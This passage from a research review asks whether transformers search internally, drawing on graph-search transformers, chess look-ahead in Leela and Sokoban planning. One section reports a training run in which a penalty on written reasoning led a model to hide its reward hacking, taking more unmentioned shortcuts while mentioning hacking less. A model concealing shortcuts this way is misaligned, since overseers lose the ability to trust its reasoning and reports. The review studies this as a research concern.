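The number of tokens in a written trace is a poor stand-in for response time. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 9,250 tokens per problem. Only 9% of those tokens explored possible approaches, while 36% carried out an approach the model had already chosen. A trace could therefore double in length because the arithmetic was longer, without any more searching.

Even if a trace contained only search, its length would be hard to interpret. In *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary search programs on the Game of 24. DFS took 1,623 steps and BFS took 3,429, but when the programs skipped states they had already visited, DFS took 1,385 and BFS took 1,306. Qin and colleagues also found that DFS sometimes produced a short trace because it had discarded the branch with the solution and run out of options, so a short trace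 can mean either an easy problem or an early failure.

### Whether the text reports the computation

People in think-aloud experiments usually have no reason to hide or tidy up their thoughts, but training can reward a language model for doing so. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning.

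Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the penalty the likely cause.

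Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was taking fewer shortcuts. The same thing could happen with search. If training penalised dead ends in the text, a model might stop writing them down but still explore them across its layers, as Qin and colleagues' model did with the step they left out. Its trace would then look like recall or a well-informed heuristic search. This is only a possibility, because Google's model was not solving search problems. Still, researchers need to know how training rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning before they compare its traces with algorithms.

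A trace can also mislead by containing a search that the answer doesn't depend on. The traces that fail the A\* check and the deep lines in four-in-a-row may both be examples. Researchers can test for this by editing the text while the model is still writing. Suppose a model has written S, A, C, A on the example graph, and a researcher inserts a false record of an earlier visit to D. A model that uses the text as the memory for a depth-first search should now skip D, return to S and try B. If it visits D anyway, it isn't relying on the written record to decide where to go next.

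## Evidence from small transformers trained on graph search

If a transformer writes only the next node of a route, its output doesn't show how it chose that node, so any search must have happened across its layers. To study such searches, researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on graph problems. They control every training graph and can inspect or replace any activation. They have worked out the algorithm in some detail for several of these networks, and it has rarely been a textbook search algorithm.

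### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the edges of a random binary tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal leaf and then the root. The model then outputs the path from the root to the goal.

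After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so a lookup table can't explain the score. As with the example graph, the paths alone don't show which search algorithm the network used.

Inside the network, Brinkmann and colleagues found backward chaining that climbs one level per layer. On the example graph, with the network at S and the goal at G, it would work like this:

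| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each edge's source to the position of its target, and copies the goal to the final position | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at G and copies its source | G, B |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at B and copies its source | G, B, S |

The climb has now reached the current node, and the node just before it, B, is the next move.

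Linear probes support the first step. After layer 1, a probe at the target's position could recover the complete edge with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect. At the source's position the score was only 0.19, because a position in this network gets no information from a target that comes later in the prompt.

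To test the climb itself, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which is activation patching between inputs for which the hypothesis implies the same content. They had proposed that the head in layer l writes the node l − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore took two trees that shared this node but could differ elsewhere, and copied the head's output from one to the other. The score is the share of performance that survives:

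share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. If the loss were 0.1 for the intact network, 2.1 for random guessing and 0.3 after the swap, the network would have kept 90% of its performance.

For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100%. This result shows what a head contributes, while ordinary patching would have shown only that the head matters. A forward search from the root should fail the test, because its contents would depend on branches near the root that differ between the two trees.

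However, each node in a tree has only one parent, so the network follows a single chain of links, with only one candidate at each step. The result therefore can't show whether its backward chaining is breadth-first or depth-first.

Layer 1 pairs up the edges, so the other five layers can climb at most five edges. Some paths in these trees are more than twice that long. The network handles longer paths partly by climbing from several nodes at once. It stores the extra partial paths at positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas. One of these positions starts from node 6 in most trees, unless node 6 is a leaf or appears later in the prompt. These climbs begin before the goal appears in the prompt. Later layers join pieces that overlap. If the final position holds the path B-C-G and another position holds A-E-B, joining them gives a path from A to G.

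Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at those positions, after layer 4, with activations from another tree. The swap had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five edges and a large effect beyond that. This is good evidence because the effect begins where the network should have too few layers to finish backward chaining from the goal.

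The network also uses a rough one-step lookahead. In the last two layers, each edge raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target, except for edges that leave the current node. With the network at S in the example graph, the scores of A and B would rise because of their outgoing edges, and the scores of C, D, E and G would fall. Children that aren't dead ends would therefore score higher, but the lookahead wouldn't separate A from B. It is more useful on long paths, because they leave fewer nodes for side branches. A path of ten edges takes 11 of the 16 nodes, which leaves five.

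This network therefore combined three methods, and testing it only on short paths would have revealed just one of them. The analysis also covered only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network had trained on shuffled lists. Preliminary checks suggested that it treats other orders similarly but stores partial paths at different positions.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

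In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2025) used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents, so a search can take a wrong turn in either direction. Their network outputs the next node on a path from the start to the goal. It also has six layers with one head each, but every position can read all the others, including later ones.

The researchers graded each problem by its required depth, roughly the number of steps a network has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps, and a network trained on them did poorly even on problems that required five. The researchers therefore generated graphs with an even spread of required depths. They made the wrong branches at least as long as the right one, and added nodes and edges so that simple cues, such as the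 number of edges at a node, wouldn't reveal the answer.

After 883 million of these examples, the network was nearly perfect on new graphs that had up to 41 nodes and required searching up to 20 levels deep. This rules out a search that advances one level per layer, because six layers could cover only six levels, or at most 12 if searches from both ends met in the middle.

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the network repeatedly merges sets of reachable nodes, which can double its reach with each layer. The network could equally store the nodes from which each node can be reached. To test the proposal, they developed a way to reconstruct the computation behind a single answer:

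1. Run the network on one graph and record its activations, attention weights and answer.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero, and then to a large value. Keep the weights whose change clearly lowers the score of the original answer.
3. Do the same in earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or the attention already marked as important.
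4. For each important weight, find out which parts of the input produced it. Replace one node's name with an unused name, or erase the information about one position, and check whether the attention score changes.
5. Work forwards from the first layer. Keep an attention step only if earlier steps could have supplied the information it depends on, and if it connects to the answer through other such steps.

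This produces a separate diagram for each graph, showing which position passed what information to which other position. The researchers counted a graph as explained if each node on the path from start to goal had an unbroken chain of merges leading from its own position in the first layer to the final answer. Across tests on 2,000 graphs, almost all examples met this criterion in the trained networks. The method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network with random weights, so the reconstruction doesn't just find merges everywhere.

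The test is lenient towards path merging because Saparov and colleagues discarded any attention step that was neither a merge nor a copy from a node reachable from the start or the goal. A complete chain of merges therefore shows that path merging could produce the answer, but the network may also have used other methods. They acknowledge that it may run other algorithms or heuristics on some graphs.

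The diagrams also showed that the network often merged smaller sets than it could have. It had more layers than it needed, so training didn't push it to double its reach at every layer. This helps explain why a network trained on depths of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. Knowing that each layer merges paths is therefore not enough to tell how far the network can search.

Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. For each maximum graph size, the researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks from different random starting weights. The share that reached 99.5% accuracy within 236 million examples fell towards zero for larger graphs. At a fixed size of 31 nodes, bigger networks reached an early plateau sooner but did not clearly find the full solution sooner. The researchers found similar results when they replaced the edge lists with sentences such as "If Alex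 is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

Writing out the steps of a depth-first search helped only partly. Three layers were enough at every graph size tested, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two can suffice, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger transformers wouldn't learn robust search through standard training. Because their experiments used small networks, they are only weak evidence for this prediction. But they do show that finding path merging on 41-node graphs isn't enough to assume that a network trained on larger graphs will use it too.

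### Finding shortest paths from coordinates

Transformers can also find short routes without tracking which nodes are reachable. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of three to ten nodes. They used about a million training examples and tested on graphs outside the training set, relabelling the nodes and shuffling the edges each time. The two-layer network reached 99.42% accuracy, while one-layer networks couldn't learn the task.

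The researchers concluded that the network gives every edge coordinates, so that edges close together in the graph have similar coordinates. From the current node, it then takes the edge whose coordinates are closest to those of an edge at the goal. They wrote this method as an ordinary program called Spectral Line Navigation.

To calculate the coordinates, the program first builds a line graph, which has one node for each original edge and links two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. It then fills in a matrix with one row and one column per edge:

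M(i, j) = 1 if i = j; −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if edges i and j share an endpoint; 0 otherwise

Here dᵢ is the number of edges that share an endpoint with edge i. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of M, which are lists of numbers that M only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is zero. In the eigenvector with the next smallest eigenvalue, edges in the same part of the graph have similar numbers.

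If the edges of the example graph run both ways, this list gives S-A the value 0.32, A-C and A-D 0.45, S-B −0.32, and B-E and B-G −0.45. The only edge at the goal is B-G. S-B is 0.12 away from it and S-A is 0.77 away, so the program moves from S to B. At B, the edges B-E and B-G have the same value, so the program needs further eigenvectors to separate them. Cohen and colleagues found that one was enough for about 80% of their graphs.

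This procedure most resembles the borderline case of a system that compares the neighbours' distances to the goal before every move, except that its distances are approximate. It is neither BFS nor DFS, because it keeps no frontier and never backtracks. The network's errors are consistent with approximate distances, since it failed mostly on graphs with many routes only slightly longer than the shortest one, where a small error in distance could change the choice.

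Evidence from the first two layers connects the network to the program. After the first layer, the distances between the network's representations of edges correlated at 0.92 with the distances between the program's coordinates, in the version with four attention heads. In the second layer, one head attended mainly to edges at the current node and another to edges at the goal.

The third finding matched a prediction about network size. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges, so Cohen and colleagues reasoned that a network would need more than 45 numbers per position to represent the matrix fully. Networks with 64 or more learned the task, while one with 32 failed. The 32-number network succeeded when they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, but failed again at 35.

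This evidence is weaker than that for backward chaining because the researchers didn't intervene on the coordinates. Any representation of how far apart edges are should correlate with the spectral distances to some extent, including one built by merging paths. A different method that stored one number per edge might need the same width. The program's accuracy of 99.32% adds little evidence, since every good shortest-path algorithm would score close to 100%. The researchers also used more eigenvectors on the graphs that needed them, which made a high score easier to reach. Knowing whether the network and the program fail on the same graphs would be more informative.

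A direct test would be to move one edge's coordinates closer to the goal's and leave everything else unchanged. If the network relies on distances between coordinates, it should take that edge even when the edge leads away from the goal.

*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (Shin, Jeong and Han, 2026), another study of shortest paths, reports something closer to BFS in a transformer trained to predict the distance between two nodes. According to the abstract, early heads set up the connections between neighbours, and a single head midway through the network performs "what resembles a breadth-first search tree selection". The evidence comes from activation patching, probes and attention patterns.

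A second abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* doesn't mention BFS. For the distance task, it describes an "adjacency-copy head" followed by layers that refine an estimate of distance. The two abstracts also describe the network differently, so they may not report the same experiments. A head that copies each node's neighbours could be part of BFS, path merging or several other algorithms. To identify BFS, researchers would also need to show the order in which the network processes the nodes.

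### When training produces a shortcut

The same network design can learn either a general method or a shortcut, depending on its training graphs. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues studied networks that receive a whole graph as a matrix and predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. The task doesn't require finding the path.

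A two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But it got almost none completely right when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-node chains, or of two separate ten-node groups in which every node is linked to all the others in its group.

These problems can reveal whether a network uses a shortcut that counts edges. In a typical random graph, two nodes with many neighbours probably belong to the same connected part. In the two fully linked groups, every node has nine neighbours, so counting them doesn't show which group a node is in. A network that followed the actual connections would handle both graphs correctly.

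Ye and colleagues explained this failure with a simplified transformer that is easier to analyse. Each layer appends its result to what it already holds instead of adding the two together. The attention step is

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

where h is the current representation, W the learned weights, n the number of nodes, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because h appears three times in this product, the step can join three stretches of path. If h covers connections of up to d steps, the result can cover 3d. The input covers one step, so L layers can cover 3ᴸ, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three.

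The network adds up powers of the graph's adjacency matrix, whose entries record which nodes are directly linked. An entry in the k-th power counts the k-step walks between two nodes, so a positive entry means they are connected. Like path merging, this method processes all pairs of nodes at once and does not visit nodes in any order.

The limit is also provably exact for networks with non-negative weights. Every L-layer network of this kind fails on some graph with a diameter (the longest shortest path between connected nodes) of 3ᴸ + 1. Networks trained without this restriction still behaved as predicted. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for connected pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27 steps apart, but neither was reliable beyond its limit. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit in practice.

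The longest path in a ten-node chain has nine steps, so the original network had enough layers to solve the two chains. It lacked suitable training data. Ye and colleagues showed that when a network treats all node labels alike, its weights split into a part that follows connections and a part that spreads totals across the whole graph. The second part produces the shortcut.

Early in training, both parts grow. Later, training on disconnected graphs penalises the shortcut because it predicts connections that don't exist. Training on connected graphs with diameters above 3ᴸ favours the shortcut, which gives the right answer even though the network can't trace the longest paths. With enough of these connected graphs in the training data, the network comes to rely on the shortcut.

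This account suggests that leaving out training graphs beyond the network's reach would fix the problem. When the researchers did so, the weights of a simplified one-layer network moved almost entirely to the part that follows connections. A standard two-layer transformer trained in the same way could then solve the two-chain graphs, and it improved on the fully linked groups. Including a few overly large graphs did no harm, but networks trained only on very easy graphs failed on longer paths that were still within their reach.

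The proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, but the experiments with standard transformers make the explanation convincing. The experiments also show why a network may not run a single algorithm, because both parts can contribute to the same answer and how much each contributes can change during training.

Under the 3ᴸ limit, two layers can cover nine steps, the longest possible distance in a ten-node graph. Depth alone therefore doesn't rule out matrix powers in the network behind Cohen and colleagues' spectral result. But that network would have had less depth available to compute them, because it first had to assemble the edges from separate tokens.

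### Routes the network does not take

If a network compares several routes before choosing one, its activations should contain information about routes it doesn't output. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture. They trained them on graphs with two correct paths and one decoy path that doesn't solve the problem. The three paths share no intermediate nodes. Paths had four nodes in the short version and six in the long one, including the start and the goal.

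The researchers used a second network to compress all the activations from the prompt, except those of the last layer, into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for the correct path that the transformer hadn't written, and for the decoy. They then calculated the mutual information between the prompt's code and each path's code:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are unrelated. A correct-to-decoy ratio above 1 means the activations contain more information about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy. The researchers used only problems the transformer had solved.

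| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The transformers clearly represented the unchosen correct path on short problems, but much less clearly on long ones. This is evidence against a search that follows one branch and stops as soon as it succeeds, because such a search should not represent the unchosen correct path more strongly than the decoy.

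The ratios don't show that the transformers compared the two routes. Backward chaining from the goal would pass through both correct paths and miss a decoy that doesn't reach the goal. A set of all the nodes that can reach the goal would likewise include both paths and exclude the decoy. In either case, the network could pick the first suitable node without comparing the routes.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal. On short paths, the activations from the prompt contained more information about the choice of the second intermediate node, next to the goal, than about the choice of the first. The transformers had to write the first node first, so a purely step-by-step forward method would more likely show the reverse. However, they also point out that the last step may be easier to determine from the list of edges.

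Measuring mutual information doesn't require training a probe for a particular answer, but the value depends on what the compression keeps, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment. They also didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the information about the second path affects the answer. A patching experiment could test this by replacing that information with information from another graph and then deleting an edge from the chosen path. If the network uses the stored second path, it should then have trouble switching to it.

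### Testing the methods on known algorithms

Researchers can also check their methods on transformers whose algorithm they already know. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. The programs use RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and the other parts of a layer can do. The published examples count tokens, sort sequences and check whether brackets match. Because the compiler assigns each variable to a known place, researchers can test whether a probe or a patching experiment finds it there.

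The untrained network in Saparov and colleagues' study can show only that the method doesn't find path merging in random weights, which don't carry out any search. To check whether the method would mistake another search algorithm for path merging, researchers would need to run the same reconstruction on a compiled transformer built to perform that other algorithm, such as backward chaining one level at a time. If the reconstruction indicated path merging there too, the result for the trained network would be much less convincing.

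Tracr's compiled transformers, however, keep each variable in a separate part of the activations, and most of their weights are zero. Trained networks tend to mix several quantities in the same activations, so a method could work well on Tracr's transformers and fail on trained ones.

InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by training networks to follow a known program. During training, the researchers swap activations between inputs and reward the network when its output changes as the program's would. They also train the parts outside the intended circuit not to affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still know which parts carry out which steps.

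These checks can show that a method fails even on networks whose algorithm is known. A method that passes may still fail on an ordinary trained network, which may contain several mechanisms at once, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network did. For graph search, the most useful test set would contain networks that give the same answers through different known algorithms, such as DFS, backward chaining and path merging.

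The table lists what researchers found in each of the trained networks and the evidence on which the identification mainly rests.

| Task | Algorithm found | Evidence that decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the path to a leaf in a 16-node tree | Backward chaining, one level per layer, with partial paths joined later and a one-step guess | Swapping a head's output between trees with the same predicted node preserved performance on paths of up to five edges. |
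| Choose the next node in a directed graph of up to 41 nodes | Merging sets of reachable nodes | Reconstructed chains of merges explained almost all examples in trained networks, and six layers handled required depths of up to 20. |
| Write a shortest path in a graph of up to ten nodes | Greedy choice by spectral distance | Distances inside the network matched the spectral ones, and the predicted minimum width held. There were no interventions. |
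| Predict the distance between two nodes | Unsettled: a BFS-like selection or copying of neighbours | Patching pointed to a single important head, but the two abstracts interpret it differently. |
| State which pairs of nodes are connected | Powers of the adjacency matrix, a shortcut based on counting edges, or a mixture | Separate chains and fully linked groups exposed the shortcut, and changing the training graphs removed it. |
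| Write one of two correct paths | Not identified, though the unchosen path is represented | The activations contained more information about the unchosen path than about a decoy. |

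## Evidence from networks that play chess and Sokoban

Researchers built the small graph-searching transformers to study how they work. Networks trained to win games are harder to analyze, because games pose more varied problems and a network may combine many methods to solve them. Strong play alone doesn't show whether a chess network looks ahead or relies on learned rules, so researchers have examined its activations.

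### Later moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores mostly the promising sequences of moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that gives every legal move a probability. A slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without search.

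The network represents each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. It scores a move using only the final activations at the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though White won't use that square until the next turn.

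Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they used a program to alter the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move.

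In layer 10, patching the landing square of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the immediate move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The square where patching had the largest effect also changed with depth. It was the altered square in early layers, the follow-up move's square (h4) in middle layers and the immediate move's square (g6) in late layers. Some part of the network must therefore carry information from h4 to g6, the reverse of the order in which the moves would be played.

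One attention head in layer 12 does much of this. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that carries information from the follow-up square to the immediate move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

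Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up move would achieve. In 78 heads, attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of puzzles whose winning line went beyond the follow-up move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different piece had little effect. This is important evidence because if the network had merely marked h4 as an important square, blocking the rook heads there should have no particular effect.

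Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the follow-up move's landing square. They modelled it on the head in layer 12, so it scores pairs of squares:

P(y | t) = exp(h_y · M h_t) / Σ_z exp(h_z · M h_t)

Here t is the landing square of the immediate move, y is a candidate for the follow-up square, h is the activations at a square, M is a matrix learned in training, and the sum runs over all squares z. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe alone doesn't explain the 92% accuracy.

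These experiments are convincing evidence of look-ahead, since the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. They don't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line and say they didn't test whether the network compares it with others.

### What the puzzle filter leaves out

People often choose chess moves without looking ahead, and a network may do the same. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected positions where simple rules were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, as a stand-in for simple rules. A puzzle had to pass three tests:

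- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered positions. They kept only alterations that made the winning move a bad one according to the full network but barely lowered the odds the weak network gave it. The patching experiments therefore target whatever the full network does that the weak one can't.

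That difference could be due to look-ahead, but the full network also has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned far subtler rules. Because the filter excludes only simple heuristics, the case for look-ahead also requires the interventions on the follow-up square.

The filter also makes the result less general. The selected puzzles can't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and the filter favors sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. The head in layer 12 also behaved differently in those puzzles, where zeroing its other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the single weight. Part of what Jenner and colleagues found may therefore be a mechanism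 for sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, and the player's next move lands on a different square. In a puzzle labelled 123, all three moves land on different squares. The head in layer 12 mattered most in 112 puzzles. In 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect, so any look-ahead there must be spread over several components.

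Cruz also looked for later moves. The player's third and fourth moves are the fifth and seventh in the line, counting both players' moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, but hardly any in some. For the seventh move, the effects were small, and a probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore fairly good up to five moves and marginal at seven.

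The head in layer 12 responded to similar arrangements of squares wherever they came in the line. It could carry information from the third, fifth or seventh move directly to the immediate move. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism. However, the head acts only once per forward pass, so it can't extend a line one move at a time. If the network does build lines that way, other parts must do it.

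A network can look ahead along one line without searching. A person might recognise a promising sacrifice, picture the mate that follows and play it without considering any other move. Search involves comparing candidates, so it is important to test whether the network also considers alternative lines.

Cruz looked for puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a high probability to one follow-up after each. The two first moves and their follow-ups also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified. Patching the landing square of one first move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other first move.

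This is evidence for a small search, in which the network generates two candidates, follows each for a few moves and chooses by comparing the results. But the network may instead score each move separately, using its likely continuation, and compare the moves only when it turns scores into probabilities. Move probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens B would still help A. The effects were also small and varied between groups of puzzles, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

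Even if this is search, it isn't a particular algorithm such as BFS or DFS. The layers process both lines at the same time, and neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues found a frontier or an order in which the network expands positions.

### Correct moves that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many failures in which a middle layer favors the winning move but the final layers replace it, so a failure doesn't always mean that the network hasn't looked far enough ahead.

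A version of a method called the logit lens shows which move the network would have played after a given layer, such as layer 10. It sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the part of the network that scores moves. The moves were sensible at every depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose to about 1,000 after layer 5, then changed little until layer 11. The last three layers raised it from 1,117 to 1,356, 1,670 and finally 2,268. Playing strength therefore begins to rise sharply at about the depth where information about the follow-up move reaches the square of the immediate move.

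Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network solves it at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filter again, but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They included a puzzle only if the network also gave the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier correct moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 in the solved set, so forgetting is not rare.

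All three signs of look-ahead were present in the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Result in forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching | The follow-up move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. |
| Zeroing one weight of the head in layer 12 | The log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, this one weight mattered more than the other 4,095 together. |
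| Probe for the follow-up move | Accuracy reached 79%, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. |

The patching and zeroing effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the winning move started with a lower probability. Look-ahead also isn't the winning move's only support. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the single weight removed it from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the others, the remaining connections were enough to keep it there.

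The forgotten moves tend to look risky. In 87.3% of the puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the winning moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to prefer safe play, which helps it in most games but hurts it in these puzzles.

They measured the preference with terms from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which give a position a number for properties such as the safety of the king. For a property c, the preference of layer l is

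Δc_l = Σ_m π_l(m) Δc_m

Here π_l(m) is the probability that layer l gives to move m, and Δc_m is how much the move changes the property. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives each move 50% has a preference of −15, while one that gives the quiet move 80% and the sacrifice 20% has a preference of 0. In Leela, late layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats than earlier layers do.

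Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations at layer 13, just before the last layer. They chose a direction that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best steering strength raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions helped far less.

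The steering experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but 71.7% probably overstates how often it is the cause. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Reducing the network's preference for safety will tend to raise its score on any set of puzzles with many winning sacrifices, whether or not an earlier layer had found the right move.

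The training objective doesn't explain the failures. Leela's network learns to predict how often a tree search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. A network that matched its training target would have played that move. The researchers think that such positions were probably absent from training, and that the network processed them in a way that worked for ordinary games.

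Forgotten puzzles extend the evidence for look-ahead to positions where the network plays the wrong move. They also weaken inferences from final answers, because a network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. This matters for safety too. Like Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues traced only the winning line, so their experiments don't add evidence that the network searches.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

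Planning is easier to see in Sokoban because a plan can be drawn on the board as a set of routes. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Researchers have studied one design in detail, a recurrent convolutional network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each square has its own activations, which the network updates mainly from those of neighboring squares. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move. It learns from rewards alone, without a program that simulates the game.

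Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network plans. They counted it as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To find the plans, researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and whether the player would later enter it and from where. Each probe received only one square's activations, so it couldn't trace a route across the board by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the activations, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

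Bush and colleagues then watched the routes develop. In their examples, the network extends some routes forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, several at a time. It sometimes abandons a short route that turns out to be blocked and forms a longer one, or sends a box to a different target. The researchers compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which works from both ends at once.

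To test whether the routes affect behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
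|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

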